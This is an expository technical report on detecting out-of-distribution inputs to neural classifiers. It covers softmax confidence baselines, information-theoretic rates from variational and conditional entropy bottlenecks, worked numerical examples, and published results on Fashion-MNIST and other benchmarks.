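# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by thresholding an information rate or a likelihood

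## What the detector decides, and the terms used

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same source as the model's training data. Inputs from that source are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other source are out-of-distribution (OOD). A classifier trained to sort photographs of clothing will label a handwritten digit or a frame of static as a type of clothing. A detector makes it possible to reject such inputs. It computes one number for each input, the score, and compares it with a fixed cut-off, the threshold. If the score is at or below the threshold, the detector accepts the input and the classifier's answer stands. If the score is above the threshold, the detector rejects the input, which can then go to a person or another system.

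### Why a classifier is confident on strange inputs

Most classifiers end in a softmax. For K classes, the network outputs K real numbers, the logits f₁, …, f_K, and the softmax turns them into probabilities, e^(f_k) / Σ_r e^(f_r). These sum to one over the classes in the training data, so the softmax has no output for "none of these". Training also doesn't require the network to learn what distinguishes its classes from everything else. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model trained only to tell trucks from cars. Given a dog, it may answer "truck" with high confidence if the features that separate trucks from cars match some features of the dog.

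The exponential makes this worse, because it turns modest gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The highest probability it assigned to any digit averaged 91%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this very common family of networks, built from units that output max(0, t), gives high confidence far from the data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes an affine function, Vx + a, inside each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one region, where every logit changes linearly with α. Unless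 V has two identical rows, the gap between the largest logit and all the others then keeps growing for almost every x, so the probability of the top class tends to 1. With two classes and a gap of 0.1α between the logits, the confidence is 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100. Dividing the logits by a constant "temperature", a popular way to soften overconfident outputs, raises the α needed to reach a given confidence but doesn't change the limit.

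As Hein and colleagues point out, the theorem needs inputs that can grow without bound, and pixel values are bounded. Later work has changed the architecture to remove the effect. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) presents a classifier with close to uniform confidence far from the training data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose logit depends on the squares of the network's features and so outgrows the other logits. But an unfamiliar photograph is not "far away" in the theorem's sense, so a classifier's confidence on such photographs has to be measured, which requires some conventions.

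### Sign, classes and error rates

In this report, s(x) is the score of an input x, and τ is the threshold. A higher score always means a more unusual input. In-distribution (ID) inputs are the positive class, so "positive" means "accepted". This is the reverse of medical usage, where a positive test indicates a problem.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, those with s(x) ≤ τ. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts. A false alarm, meaning a rejected ID input, therefore lowers the TPR and doesn't affect the FPR. Raising τ can raise both rates and never lowers either, so an FPR is hard to interpret without the TPR at the same threshold. The usual measure is FPR95, the FPR at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, and lower is better. A detector that assigns scores at random has an FPR95 of 95%, because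 it accepts ID and OOD inputs at the same rate.

AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as τ varies, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as one half. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. An AUROC well below 50% means the score ranks the two groups backwards. Papers differ in which group they call positive and in the sign of the score. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that swapping the classes and negating the score together does not change AUROC. The same change can alter FPR95, because FPR95 fixes the acceptance rate of one particular group.

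### The baseline: the classifier's own confidence

The score that needs the least extra computation is the probability of the top class, which the classifier already outputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated a low value as a sign of an OOD input. A related score is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes share it equally. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, write the two scores as −max p_k and H, so that higher means more uncertain, which matches the convention above.

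Misleading confidence scores can still be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs, because the detector only needs their order. The MNIST network gave noise images 91% confidence, but it gave most real digits more, so confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 90%. The AUROC varied considerably for other pairs in the same experiments. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached 95% against photographs of scenes. The MNIST network reached 85% against typeface characters. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* reached only 61% against text from weblogs, whose style is close to newswire.

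Pearce and colleagues asked why softmax confidence works as a detector when it has no obvious way to register unfamiliarity. They found AUROCs from 75% to 99% across image datasets and architectures. Purpose-built uncertainty methods typically added only 1 to 5 points. Part of their explanation is that a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its own classes. An unfamiliar image tends to activate those features weakly, or in combinations that never occurred in training. Weak activations bring the logits closer together, which flattens the softmax output. When the score failed, the main cause was overlap between unfamiliar and familiar inputs in the network's last layer, rather than the runaway extrapolation described by the ReLU theorem.

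*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and says their baseline is still not easy to beat. Li and colleagues agree that it remains highly competitive, which they think reflects badly on the field. They tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes, and found that scores computed from the classifier's outputs, such as top probability and entropy, had an average FPR95 above 60%. For a language model that classified whether one sentence follows from another, with 96.3% accuracy on its own data, the FPR95 was above 95% on one out-of-distribution dataset and above 92% on another, about what guessing would give.

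### Foreign, misclassified and ambiguous inputs

Some of these failures come from using one number to answer several questions. An OOD input comes from the wrong source, while misclassified and ambiguous ID inputs both come from the right source. A misclassified input gets the wrong label, and an ambiguous input fits more than one label, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. The classifier may well label an ambiguous input correctly, and some misclassified inputs are not ambiguous. A detector of the kind described here is supposed to reject only OOD inputs.

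Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error detection and OOD detection as separate tasks but used the same score for both. Their MNIST results show how poorly that score can distinguish the two problems. The network's top probability averaged 86% on digits it misread and 91% on noise, so a user who saw only the confidence would have somewhat more reason to doubt the digits.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) study ambiguity in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They use the standard distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and does not shrink with more data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data and does shrink. To separate the two, they built Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary digits with deliberately ambiguous ones, and used images of clothing as the OOD set. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous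 ones well. On the clothing it took arbitrary values, and one model could give an image low entropy while another trained on the same data gave it high entropy. Standard benchmarks tend to hide this problem because they contain so few ambiguous images. Li and colleagues found it in ImageNet by selecting photographs to which several labels apply. The confidence scores separated these ID images from an OOD set with an AUROC of only around 60%.

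A score that is not computed from the network's label predictions can disagree with entropy. *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and Dillon, 2018) gives examples from a network trained on images of clothing. The network yields both an entropy and a rate, which measures how far an input's internal code departs from the codes typical of the training data. Some test images had a low rate and a high entropy, meaning the network treated them as normal clothing but split its prediction between two types. A handbag with an unusually long handle had a high rate but a confident label. Entropy was better at detecting the network's own errors, with an AUROC of 91.2% against 84.7% for the rate, but the rate had the higher AUROC on all four OOD sets in the study.

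The handbag came from the ordinary test set, so it is an ID input, but a strict threshold on the rate would reject it. A score can measure only how unusual an input is, not whether it came from another source. Li and colleagues distinguish semantic shifts, which bring in classes the model has never seen, from covariate shifts, which change how an input looks but not its label. A typewritten 7 given to a network trained on handwriting is OOD, yet the network may read it correctly. So accepting or rejecting an input doesn't establish whether the network's answer is correct.

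### Why rare events cost long codes

Rate and likelihood, the two families of score that don't use the labels at detection time, are both based on the idea from information theory that an efficient code uses few symbols for common events and many for rare ones. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of the field, Shannon gave the example of telegraphy, which already used a single dot for the common letter E and longer sequences for the infrequent Q, X and Z.

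Suppose that codewords are strings of 0s and 1s and that none is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends. Choosing the word 0 rules out every other string that starts with 0, which is half of all strings. In general, a word of length ℓ uses up a share 2^(−ℓ) of all strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than one. The average message is shortest when each event's share equals its probability p, which gives a codeword length of −log₂ p bits. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

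If a shop's stock photographs are half shirts, a quarter trousers, an eighth bags and an eighth boots, the best codewords have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, such as 0, 10, 110 and 111. The average length is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits, which is the entropy of the source and describes how varied the stock is. The entropy of a classifier's output uses the same formula on a different distribution, and describes how uncertain the classification of a single picture is.

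A second shop's photographs are one-eighth shirts, one-eighth trousers, one-quarter bags and one-half boots. Encoding them with the first shop's code raises the average length to 2.625 bits, although a code built for the second shop would again need only 1.75. The excess, 0.875 bits or about 0.61 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the second distribution from the first. In general, KL[P || Q] = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) is the average number of extra bits or nats needed to code events from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero only when P and Q are the same, and swapping them generally changes the value.

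When P puts all its weight on one event, the KL divergence of P from Q equals the negative log-probability of that event under Q, which links the two scores. If the photograph is certainly of boots, the sum has a single term, log₂(1 / ⅛) = 3 bits, which is the length of the codeword for boots. For a shirt it is 1 bit. A likelihood score is a code length of this sort for the input itself, while the rate is a KL divergence between the distribution of codes for one input and a distribution learned over all training inputs.

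Images and internal codes are usually treated as continuous, so any exact value has probability zero, and one uses probability density instead, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. If one rounds x to cells of a small size δ, the cell around x has probability of about p(x)·δ, and its code length is −log p(x) − log δ. The second term is the same for every input, so dropping it doesn't change the ranking, but the result is no longer a code length and can be negative. For example, a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 has density 10, which gives −log₂ 10, or about −3.3 bits. For the same reason, entropy can be negative for continuous variables, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Information Theory* states. In a KL divergence the δ cancels, so the divergence is never negative.

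Using density to screen a network's inputs goes back to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Bishop, who worked on monitoring the flow of oil in pipelines, was concerned that nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and he named novel inputs as an important source of error. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits him with first proposing generative models for detecting such inputs, with a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood. appliedAI's *perfect density models* states the rule as accepting x when p(x) > λ, with λ chosen so that the accepted region holds 99% of the probability of normal data. In the terms used here, the score is −log p(x), the threshold is −log λ and the TPR is 99%. Roberts and Tarassenko published a similar method in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network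 for Novelty Detection* (1994). They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the "normal" states of a system and used it to detect epileptic seizures in medical recordings.

Neither method needs examples of OOD inputs, which is the approach's main appeal. But both assume that such inputs fall where the density of normal data is low.

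## Computing the rate of an input

The rate applies the same assumption to a compressed code of the input. Computing it takes four steps:

1. Train an encoder e(z|x), a marginal m(z) and a classifier q(y|z) together on labelled ID data. The encoder maps an input x to a probability distribution over codes z, which are short lists of numbers. The marginal is a single distribution that should cover the codes of all training inputs. The classifier predicts the label y from a code.
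2. Freeze all three.
3. Run the new input through the encoder to get its distribution over codes.
4. Compute the KL divergence of that distribution from the marginal.

The result is the rate,

R(x) = KL[e(z|x) || m(z)] = E[log e(z|x) − log m(z)],

where E denotes an average, here over codes z drawn from e(z|x). The name refers to the extra bits that a KL divergence counts, as Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) explain in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*.

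### Deriving the training objective

If predicting the label were the only goal, the encoder could simply copy the input into the code, and the marginal would have to model raw images. The information bottleneck, an idea of Naftali Tishby and colleagues, limits how much the code may retain. It measures this by the mutual information I(X;Z), the average number of nats that a code reveals about the input. Formally, I(X;Z) is the average KL divergence of e(z|x) from p(z), where p(z) = ∫ p(x) e(z|x) dx is the true distribution of codes over all the data. The goal is to make I(Z;Y), the information about the label, as large as possible while I(X;Z) stays under a cap. Replacing the cap with a price β ≥ 0 gives

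max I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X).

Neither quantity is practical to compute for a neural network, because p(z) is an integral over all possible inputs and the true p(y|z) depends on p(z). *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced each quantity with a bound, which gave the variational information bottleneck (VIB).

The label information can be written as I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)], where H(Y) is the entropy of the labels. The KL divergence of p(y|z) from the classifier q(y|z) cannot be negative, so E[log p(y|z)] is at least E[log q(y|z)]. Hence

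I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)].

H(Y) depends only on the dataset, so training can ignore it.

For the information about the input, take the average rate over the data and add and subtract log p(z):

E[R(x)] = E[log e(z|x) − log p(z)] + E[log p(z) − log m(z)] = I(X;Z) + KL[p(z) || m(z)].

Since the last term is never negative, the average rate is an upper bound on I(X;Z), with equality only when the learned marginal matches the true one. Tavakoli and Bose prove the bound this way in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026), and *A Geometric Lens on Physics-Aligned Data Compression* (2026) gives the same derivation for learned compression. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) credits the bound to Barber and Agakov (2003).

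Putting the two bounds together gives the loss that VIB training minimises:

E[−log q(y|z)] + β E[R(x)].

The loss uses a lower bound on the label information and an upper bound on the input information, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the original objective. Alemi and colleagues train the encoder by gradient descent. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and they set z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Because the randomness comes only from ε, gradients can pass through μ and σ. One draw of ε per input gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

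The bound applies to the average over ID data. The loss does not specify a rate for inputs from other sources, so whether OOD inputs have high rates is an empirical question.

Papers differ in which term β multiplies. In both VIB papers by Alemi and colleagues, it multiplies I(Z;X), so a large β means strong compression. In *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, Fischer (2020) applies it to the label term, which has the opposite effect. Tavakoli and Bose write the original problem as Fischer does, but in training they multiply the rate by λ = 1/β. A β of 0.01 in the VIB papers corresponds to a β of 100 in the other two. Below, β always multiplies the rate.

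### From a code to a number

If the encoder outputs a Gaussian with independent coordinates and the marginal is a standard Gaussian, N(0, I), the rate has a closed form:

R = ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j²).

In a code with one coordinate, an input encoded with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a rate of ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) ≈ 0.82 nats. An input encoded with mean 4 and the same standard deviation has a rate of ½(16 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) ≈ 8.32 nats. A detector with a threshold of 3 nats would accept the first input and reject the second.

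Suppose that the encoder maps an OOD input to exactly N(0,1). Its rate is 0, the lowest possible value, so the detector accepts it at any threshold. The rate is low when an input's code distribution resembles the marginal, and a vague code spread over the whole marginal matches it exactly. If every ID input has standard deviation 0.5, none can have a rate below 0.32 nats, the value at mean 0, so the detector ranks the OOD input as more normal than all the ID inputs.

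The same example illustrates the bound. If the means of the ID inputs follow a Gaussian with variance 0.75, the codes have variance 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so the true marginal is N(0,1). With this marginal, the average rate is 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit, which equals I(X;Z). If the learned marginal is too wide, N(0, 2²), the average rate rises to 1.01 nats. The extra 0.32 nats is the KL divergence of the true marginal from the learned one.

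When the marginal is a mixture of Gaussians, log m(z) is the logarithm of a sum and the KL divergence has no closed form. The usual remedy is a Monte Carlo average: draw S codes z₁, …, z_S from e(z|x) and compute

R ≈ (1/S) Σ_s [log e(z_s|x) − log m(z_s)].

The estimate is right on average, but single-draw estimates vary. For the input with mean 1, a draw at z = 0 gives −1.31 nats, although the true rate can't be negative. Single-draw estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.73 nats, so an average of 30 draws has a standard error of about 0.13 nats.

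### The conditional entropy bottleneck

VIB puts a price on everything in the code, including the label information that the classifier needs. Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) penalises only the residual information, I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z), which is what the code reveals about the input beyond its label. In place of the marginal, the training objective uses a backward encoder b(z|y), a learned distribution over codes for each class. The argument that bounded I(X;Z) then works within each class:

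E[log e(z|x) − log b(z|y)] ≥ I(X;Z|Y).

CEB training minimises

E[log e(z|x) − log b(z|y) − γ log q(y|z)], with γ = e^ρ.

The parameter ρ can be any real number, and a higher ρ means less compression. Substituting the definition of residual information shows that the exact CEB and information bottleneck objectives are equivalent, with β = 1/(1 + e^ρ), which is ½ at ρ = 0. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) describes the trainable version of CEB as a tighter approximation to that objective than VIB, because b(z|y) is given the label while VIB's marginal has to cover all classes without it.

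Fischer's target for training is the "minimum necessary information" point,

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y).

At this point, the code contains all the information the input carries about the label and nothing else, so the residual information is zero. If each image has one definite label and ten classes are equally common, I(X;Y) equals the entropy of the labels, log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. In theory, a sufficiently powerful model reaches this point at ρ = 0. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, Fischer measured 2.3 nats at ρ = 0 for both CEB and VIB. During training, the estimated residual information also shows how far a model is from this point, provided its classifier is optimal. The rate alone doesn't show this, because it includes both label information and residual information.

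The backward encoder b(z|y) can't score new inputs because it needs the label y. A new input has no label, and an OOD input may not have a correct one. The classifier's predicted label could be used instead, but then the score would depend on a prediction that may be wrong. Fischer instead trained a marginal m(z) alongside each CEB model, using a separate optimizer so that fitting the marginal didn't alter the encoder. At test time the rate is KL[e(z|x) || m(z)], as in VIB.

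CEB requires few changes to an existing classifier. Fischer and Alemi replaced the final softmax layer with one that outputs the mean f(x) of a Gaussian with unit variance, added standard Gaussian noise, and put a linear classifier on top. The backward encoder then consists of one learned mean μ_y per class, and the residual term is half the squared distance between f(x) and μ_y.

### Choosing the code, the marginal and the compression

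**Size of the code.** Published codes have between 2 and 1,024 dimensions. In their 2018 study of clothing images, Alemi and colleagues used three dimensions, and Fischer used four. A small code makes the marginal density easier to fit, because density is hard to estimate in many dimensions. It also makes correlated Gaussians practical, since a covariance matrix has 6 free entries in three dimensions and 32,896 in 256.

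An unusual coordinate can also be hard to detect in a large code. In the one-dimensional example, the rates of ID inputs have a standard deviation of 0.53 nats, and the coordinate at mean 4 has a rate 7.6 nats above the average. With 256 independent coordinates of this kind, the total rate of ID inputs has a standard deviation of about 8.5 nats, so one coordinate at mean 4 would be hard to notice. With three coordinates, it would raise the total by more than eight standard deviations.

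A code can be too small for the task, though. On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues got clearly worse classification with a two-dimensional code than with a 256-dimensional one. A small code also leaves fewer directions in which an OOD input can differ.

**Form of the marginal.** A fixed N(0, I) needs no fitting and allows the rate to be computed in closed form. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) describes this as a possibly loose approximation, since the best choice is the true distribution of codes. For a classifier, that distribution usually has one cluster per class. A single Gaussian covering ten clusters gives high density to the empty space between them, so an OOD input whose code falls there gets a low rate.

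A marginal that is too wide also weakens the score. With N(0, 2²) in the one-dimensional example, the difference in rate between the inputs at means 1 and 4 shrinks from 7.5 nats to 1.9. Mixtures can follow the clusters more closely. Alemi and colleagues used 200 Gaussians with their three-dimensional code, and Fischer used 240 in four dimensions. Fischer also computed a lower bound on I(X;Z) by replacing m(z) with the average of the encoder's distributions over a batch of inputs. The average rate minus this lower bound is an upper limit on how badly the marginal fits.

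More components don't guarantee a good marginal. Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a VIB with a ten-part mixture and an eight-dimensional code on CIFAR-10, and it was a far worse detector than their own method, the Distance Aware Bottleneck. The average of the training encodings is their centroid, the single distribution with the smallest average KL divergence from the encodings. The Distance Aware Bottleneck replaces this centroid with a codebook of several Gaussians. During training, each input is assigned to the entries with probabilities that favour the closest ones, and the entries then move to fit their inputs. The score is the average KL divergence from the input's encoding to the entries, weighted by those probabilities. Each divergence is between two Gaussians, so the score can be computed in closed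 form, without sampling. With one entry, the method reduces to VIB.

If the weight β on the rate is too large, the code loses information needed for classification. On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues found that the error rate rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where the code held less than log₂ 10 bits and could no longer represent ten classes. Their best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01 and roughly 10 to 100 bits. On ImageNet, the best model used about 45 bits per image, although a thousand balanced classes require only 10. With no penalty, the code held over 10,000 bits and accuracy was slightly lower. Without the penalty, the encoder's standard deviations shrink towards zero and the code becomes almost deterministic.

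A small network can also fail to train at the theoretical target of ρ = 0. Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB models on CIFAR-10 with ρ from −1 to 5, and every model below ρ = 1 collapsed to chance accuracy. They recommend values slightly above 0 for models of modest size, and values closer to 0 as capacity grows.

To avoid the collapse, Tavakoli and Bose train a network without a rate penalty, freeze it, and fit a small compressor and classifier on top for each level of compression. Accuracy averaged 65.6% over eight levels and four image datasets, compared with 57.3% for VIBs trained end to end, with most of the advantage at strong compression. They didn't test OOD detection. Fischer concluded that keeping too little information harms detection, but keeping more than the minimum may not. This favours mild compression, and accuracy on held-out ID data is enough to reveal a collapse.

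**Number of samples.** Most of the computation is in the encoder, which runs only once per input, so taking more samples from a small code adds little computation. The 2018 study by Alemi and colleagues found that a few dozen samples gave predictions with surprisingly low variance. In the 2016 paper, a dozen were enough for classification. With too few samples, an input near the threshold can pass on one run and fail on the next. The closed form avoids this but requires a simpler marginal.

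### What a compressed code can miss

The rate depends on an input only through e(z|x). If the encoder gives an OOD input the same distribution as some ID input, the two have the same rate, and no other score computed from the code can separate them. This can happen when the inputs differ only in something the encoder discards, and the purpose of the bottleneck is to discard whatever doesn't help predict the label.

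At the minimum-necessary-information point, the code of a training image depends only on its class. If the ten classes occupy separate regions and the marginal is the average of their distributions, every ID input has a rate of exactly log 10, or about 2.3 nats. A photograph of a curtain that the encoder places among the dresses has the same rate. Its rate will differ only if the encoder places it elsewhere, which training on clothes does not guarantee.

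*Fixing a Broken ELBO* shows what a code loses as compression increases. Alemi and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct MNIST digits from their codes, with reconstruction error in place of the label loss. At β = 0.1, the average rate was 156 nats and the reconstructions were nearly perfect. At β = 1, the rate was 6.2 nats, and the code kept the digit's class and stroke width but lost details of style. For example, a 2 was reconstructed with a loop at the bottom. At β = 1.1, the rate was 0.0004 nats, and an 8 was reconstructed as a 3. A detector that used the 6.2-nat code would probably miss digits that were out of distribution only in such details of style. A classifier's code may lose even more, because it doesn't have to support reconstruction.

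Ordinary encoders can lose this evidence too. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict properties of materials, compares detectors with probes, which are small classifiers trained to tell ID from OOD inputs using the encoder's features. On three tasks, a linear probe had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.50, which is chance. Nonlinear probes never exceeded 0.63 on tasks of this kind. When even a probe can't separate ID from OOD inputs, a better threshold or a different score on the same features is unlikely to help.

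*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead designs the code for detection. It adapts the information bottleneck to preserve whether an input is ID or OOD, rather than its class, so the features have to keep the two groups' distributions far apart. This requires an assumption about what OOD inputs look like, while computing the rate does not.

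### Rate, entropy and joint likelihood

A trained VIB network can also score an input by the classifier's entropy, which is computed by averaging q(y|z) over the sampled codes and taking the entropy of the resulting label probabilities. The entropy depends on where the code lies relative to the boundaries between classes, while the rate depends on how well the marginal covers the code, so the long-handled handbag in the earlier example could have both a high rate and a confident label. In a two-dimensional version of their clothing network, Alemi and colleagues found that the ten images with the highest rates lay either near class boundaries or far from the dense regions. Two of these images each showed two pairs of trousers, which is rare in the dataset, but the network still labelled them correctly.

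Alemi and colleagues also tested p(y,z|x), which they approximate as m(z)q(y|z), the marginal density of the code times the classifier's probability for a label. Its negative logarithm, −log m(z) − log q(y|z), rises when the code is rare or the classifier's prediction is uncertain. It therefore combines how foreign an input is with how ambiguous it is, which the rate and the entropy measure separately. The rate had a higher AUROC than this score on all four of their OOD sets.

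The two scores also treat the width of the code distribution differently. The rate is the average of −log m(z) minus the entropy of e(z|x), so the high entropy of a wide code lowers it. The joint likelihood does not include this entropy term. In the one-dimensional example, the OOD input encoded as N(0,1) has the lowest rate, but its average −log m(z) is 1.42 nats, the same as the average for ID inputs. Without the entropy term, this input would move from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, and a threshold that accepts most ID inputs would still accept it.

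## What tests of rate thresholds have found

Alemi and colleagues introduced the rate of a VIB as an OOD score in 2018. They trained two classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, both built on the same type of residual network. The baseline passed the network's output straight to a softmax classifier, while the VIB first passed it through a three-dimensional Gaussian code, with a mixture of 200 Gaussians as the marginal. The two were about equally accurate, at 92.9% for the baseline and 92.8% for the VIB.

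Each test mixed the original Fashion-MNIST test images with one of four OOD sets: random noise, MNIST digits, the test images mirrored left to right, and the test images mirrored top to bottom. Noise and digits look nothing like clothing. Mirroring doesn't change an image's brightness or contrast, so a detector can succeed on the mirrored sets only by registering the orientation of the clothes. The results below are FPR95 / AUROC, in per cent.

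| OOD set | Baseline, entropy | Baseline, entropy at temperature 100 | VIB, entropy | VIB, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 79.5 / 87.3 | 0.6 / 99.2 | 43.8 / 90.8 | 9.6 / 97.6 |
| MNIST digits | 78.4 / 73.2 | 41.9 / 88.9 | 63.3 / 83.2 | 27.3 / 92.7 |
| Mirrored left to right | 86.7 / 66.0 | 77.1 / 67.8 | 81.1 / 65.7 | 73.0 / 68.7 |
| Mirrored top to bottom | 64.5 / 85.6 | 38.5 / 92.1 | 45.0 / 86.4 | 34.4 / 89.7 |

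A threshold on the rate that accepts 95% of the clothing images also accepts 27.3% of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set. A threshold set the same way on the baseline's entropy would accept about 78%. Some of this improvement came from the VIB's training rather than from using the rate as the score, since the VIB's entropy also had a lower FPR95 than the baseline's on all four sets.

Dividing the baseline's logits by a temperature of 100 removed much of the rate's lead. The scaled baseline was better on noise and had the higher AUROC on upside-down clothes, and only on MNIST was it clearly worse. When the temperature T is much larger than the differences between the K logits, the entropy is approximately

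log K − Var(f) / (2T²),

where Var(f) is the variance of the logits. The scaled score therefore ranks inputs by how little their logits spread, which may explain its success on noise. Alemi and colleagues say that scaling also improved the VIB's entropy substantially, but they give no figures, so the rate may not be the best score that a VIB can offer.

### Errors and mirrored clothes

By FPR95 too, entropy was better than the rate at finding the network's own errors. For this task, FPR95 is the share of misclassified images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of the correctly classified ones. FPR95 was 44.8% for the VIB's entropy, 63.1% for the rate and 83.0% for the scaled baseline.

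The formula for the scaled entropy suggests why scaling hurts. An image that fits two classes equally well might have two logits of 20 and eight of 0. Its ordinary entropy is high, at log 2, but the variance of its logits is 64, compared with 36 for an image with one logit of 20 and nine of 0. At temperature 100, the ambiguous image therefore has the lower scaled entropy and counts as more normal. The rate fails instead because a common code can still lie between two classes.

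Even the highest rates were weak evidence that an image was OOD. Alemi and colleagues looked at 10,000 ordinary and 10,000 upside-down images together, using the version of the network with a two-dimensional code. Only five of the ten images with the highest rates were upside down. The others included the two pictures of double trousers and two coats that the model found unusual.

Many images mirrored left to right are not really foreign, since a mirrored T-shirt is still a normal T-shirt, so the rate's FPR95 of 73.0% on them is less of a failure than it looks. For most classes, the rates of mirrored and original images overlapped heavily. The exceptions were sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, which nearly always point left in the dataset and make up three of its ten equally common classes. A detector that detected every mirrored shoe but could not distinguish the other mirrored clothes from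 the originals would have an FPR95 of about 0.7 × 95% = 66.5% and an AUROC of about 65%. The rate's FPR95 was close to that detector's, and its AUROC was slightly higher.

*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) lists results from earlier papers for the same pairing of clothing and digits. It gives an AUROC of 94.1% for the VIB, close to the original 92.7%, and 74.6% for a classifier's entropy. The Mahalanobis distance between an input's features and those of the training classes, which also uses the training labels, reached 94.2% with one network and 98.6% with another. The rate was therefore a good score on this test by the standards of 2021, but not the best.

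### Varying the compression

Fischer tested how detection depends on the training objective and the strength of compression by training 60 networks on Fashion-MNIST, all with the same architecture and hyperparameters. There were four networks of each of 15 types: a deterministic classifier, seven VIB models and seven CEB models, with ρ from −1 to 5. The detection results cover four types: the deterministic classifier, VIB at ρ = 0 and ρ = 4 (VIB₀ and VIB₄), and CEB at ρ = 0 (CEB₀). VIB₄ (β ≈ 0.018) was much less compressed than VIB₀ (β = 0.5).

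Three of the OOD sets were the same as in the 2018 study. In place of the images mirrored left to right, Fischer used adversarial images, which the Carlini–Wagner attack produces by making small changes to a test image until the classifier mislabels it. The FPR95s, in per cent, were:

| OOD set | Deterministic, entropy | VIB₀, rate | VIB₄, rate | CEB₀, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 35.8 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
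| MNIST digits | 59.0 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Mirrored top to bottom | 66.8 | 17.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial images | 15.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

VIB₄ and CEB₀ rejected nearly every OOD image, but some of the AUROCs listed beside these figures are too low to be consistent with them, so the table contains errors. VIB₀ accepted four-fifths of the noise images, far more than the deterministic classifier did, so thresholding a rate does not guarantee good detection.

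Fischer's explanation is that VIB₀ compressed too much. Its accuracy was noticeably lower than the other models', which indicates that its code had lost information about the label. VIB₄ kept more information than the task requires, and its detection didn't suffer. The heavy penalty may have led VIB₀'s encoder to give noise a vague code, like the OOD input's code in the one-dimensional example.

Fischer measured the same 2.3 nats in VIB₀ and CEB₀, so the total amount of information doesn't explain the difference between them. If Fischer's account is right, the two models differed in how much of that information concerned the label. The detection results include only two settings of VIB, so they don't show where between ρ = 0 and ρ = 4 the failure begins.

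Accuracy can reveal a failure like that of VIB₀, but it helps little in choosing among milder settings. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, trained VIB versions of a 20-layer residual network on 40,000 images from CIFAR-10. With β set to 0, 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, average accuracy stayed between 80.9% and 81.5%.

The adversarial attack succeeded on 100% of attempts against the deterministic classifier, 55.2% against VIB₄ and 35.8% against CEB₀, and the rate threshold then flagged the altered images. But Fischer ran the attack with its default settings. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool the classifier while keeping the rate low, and Fischer notes that such attacks have defeated earlier detection methods.

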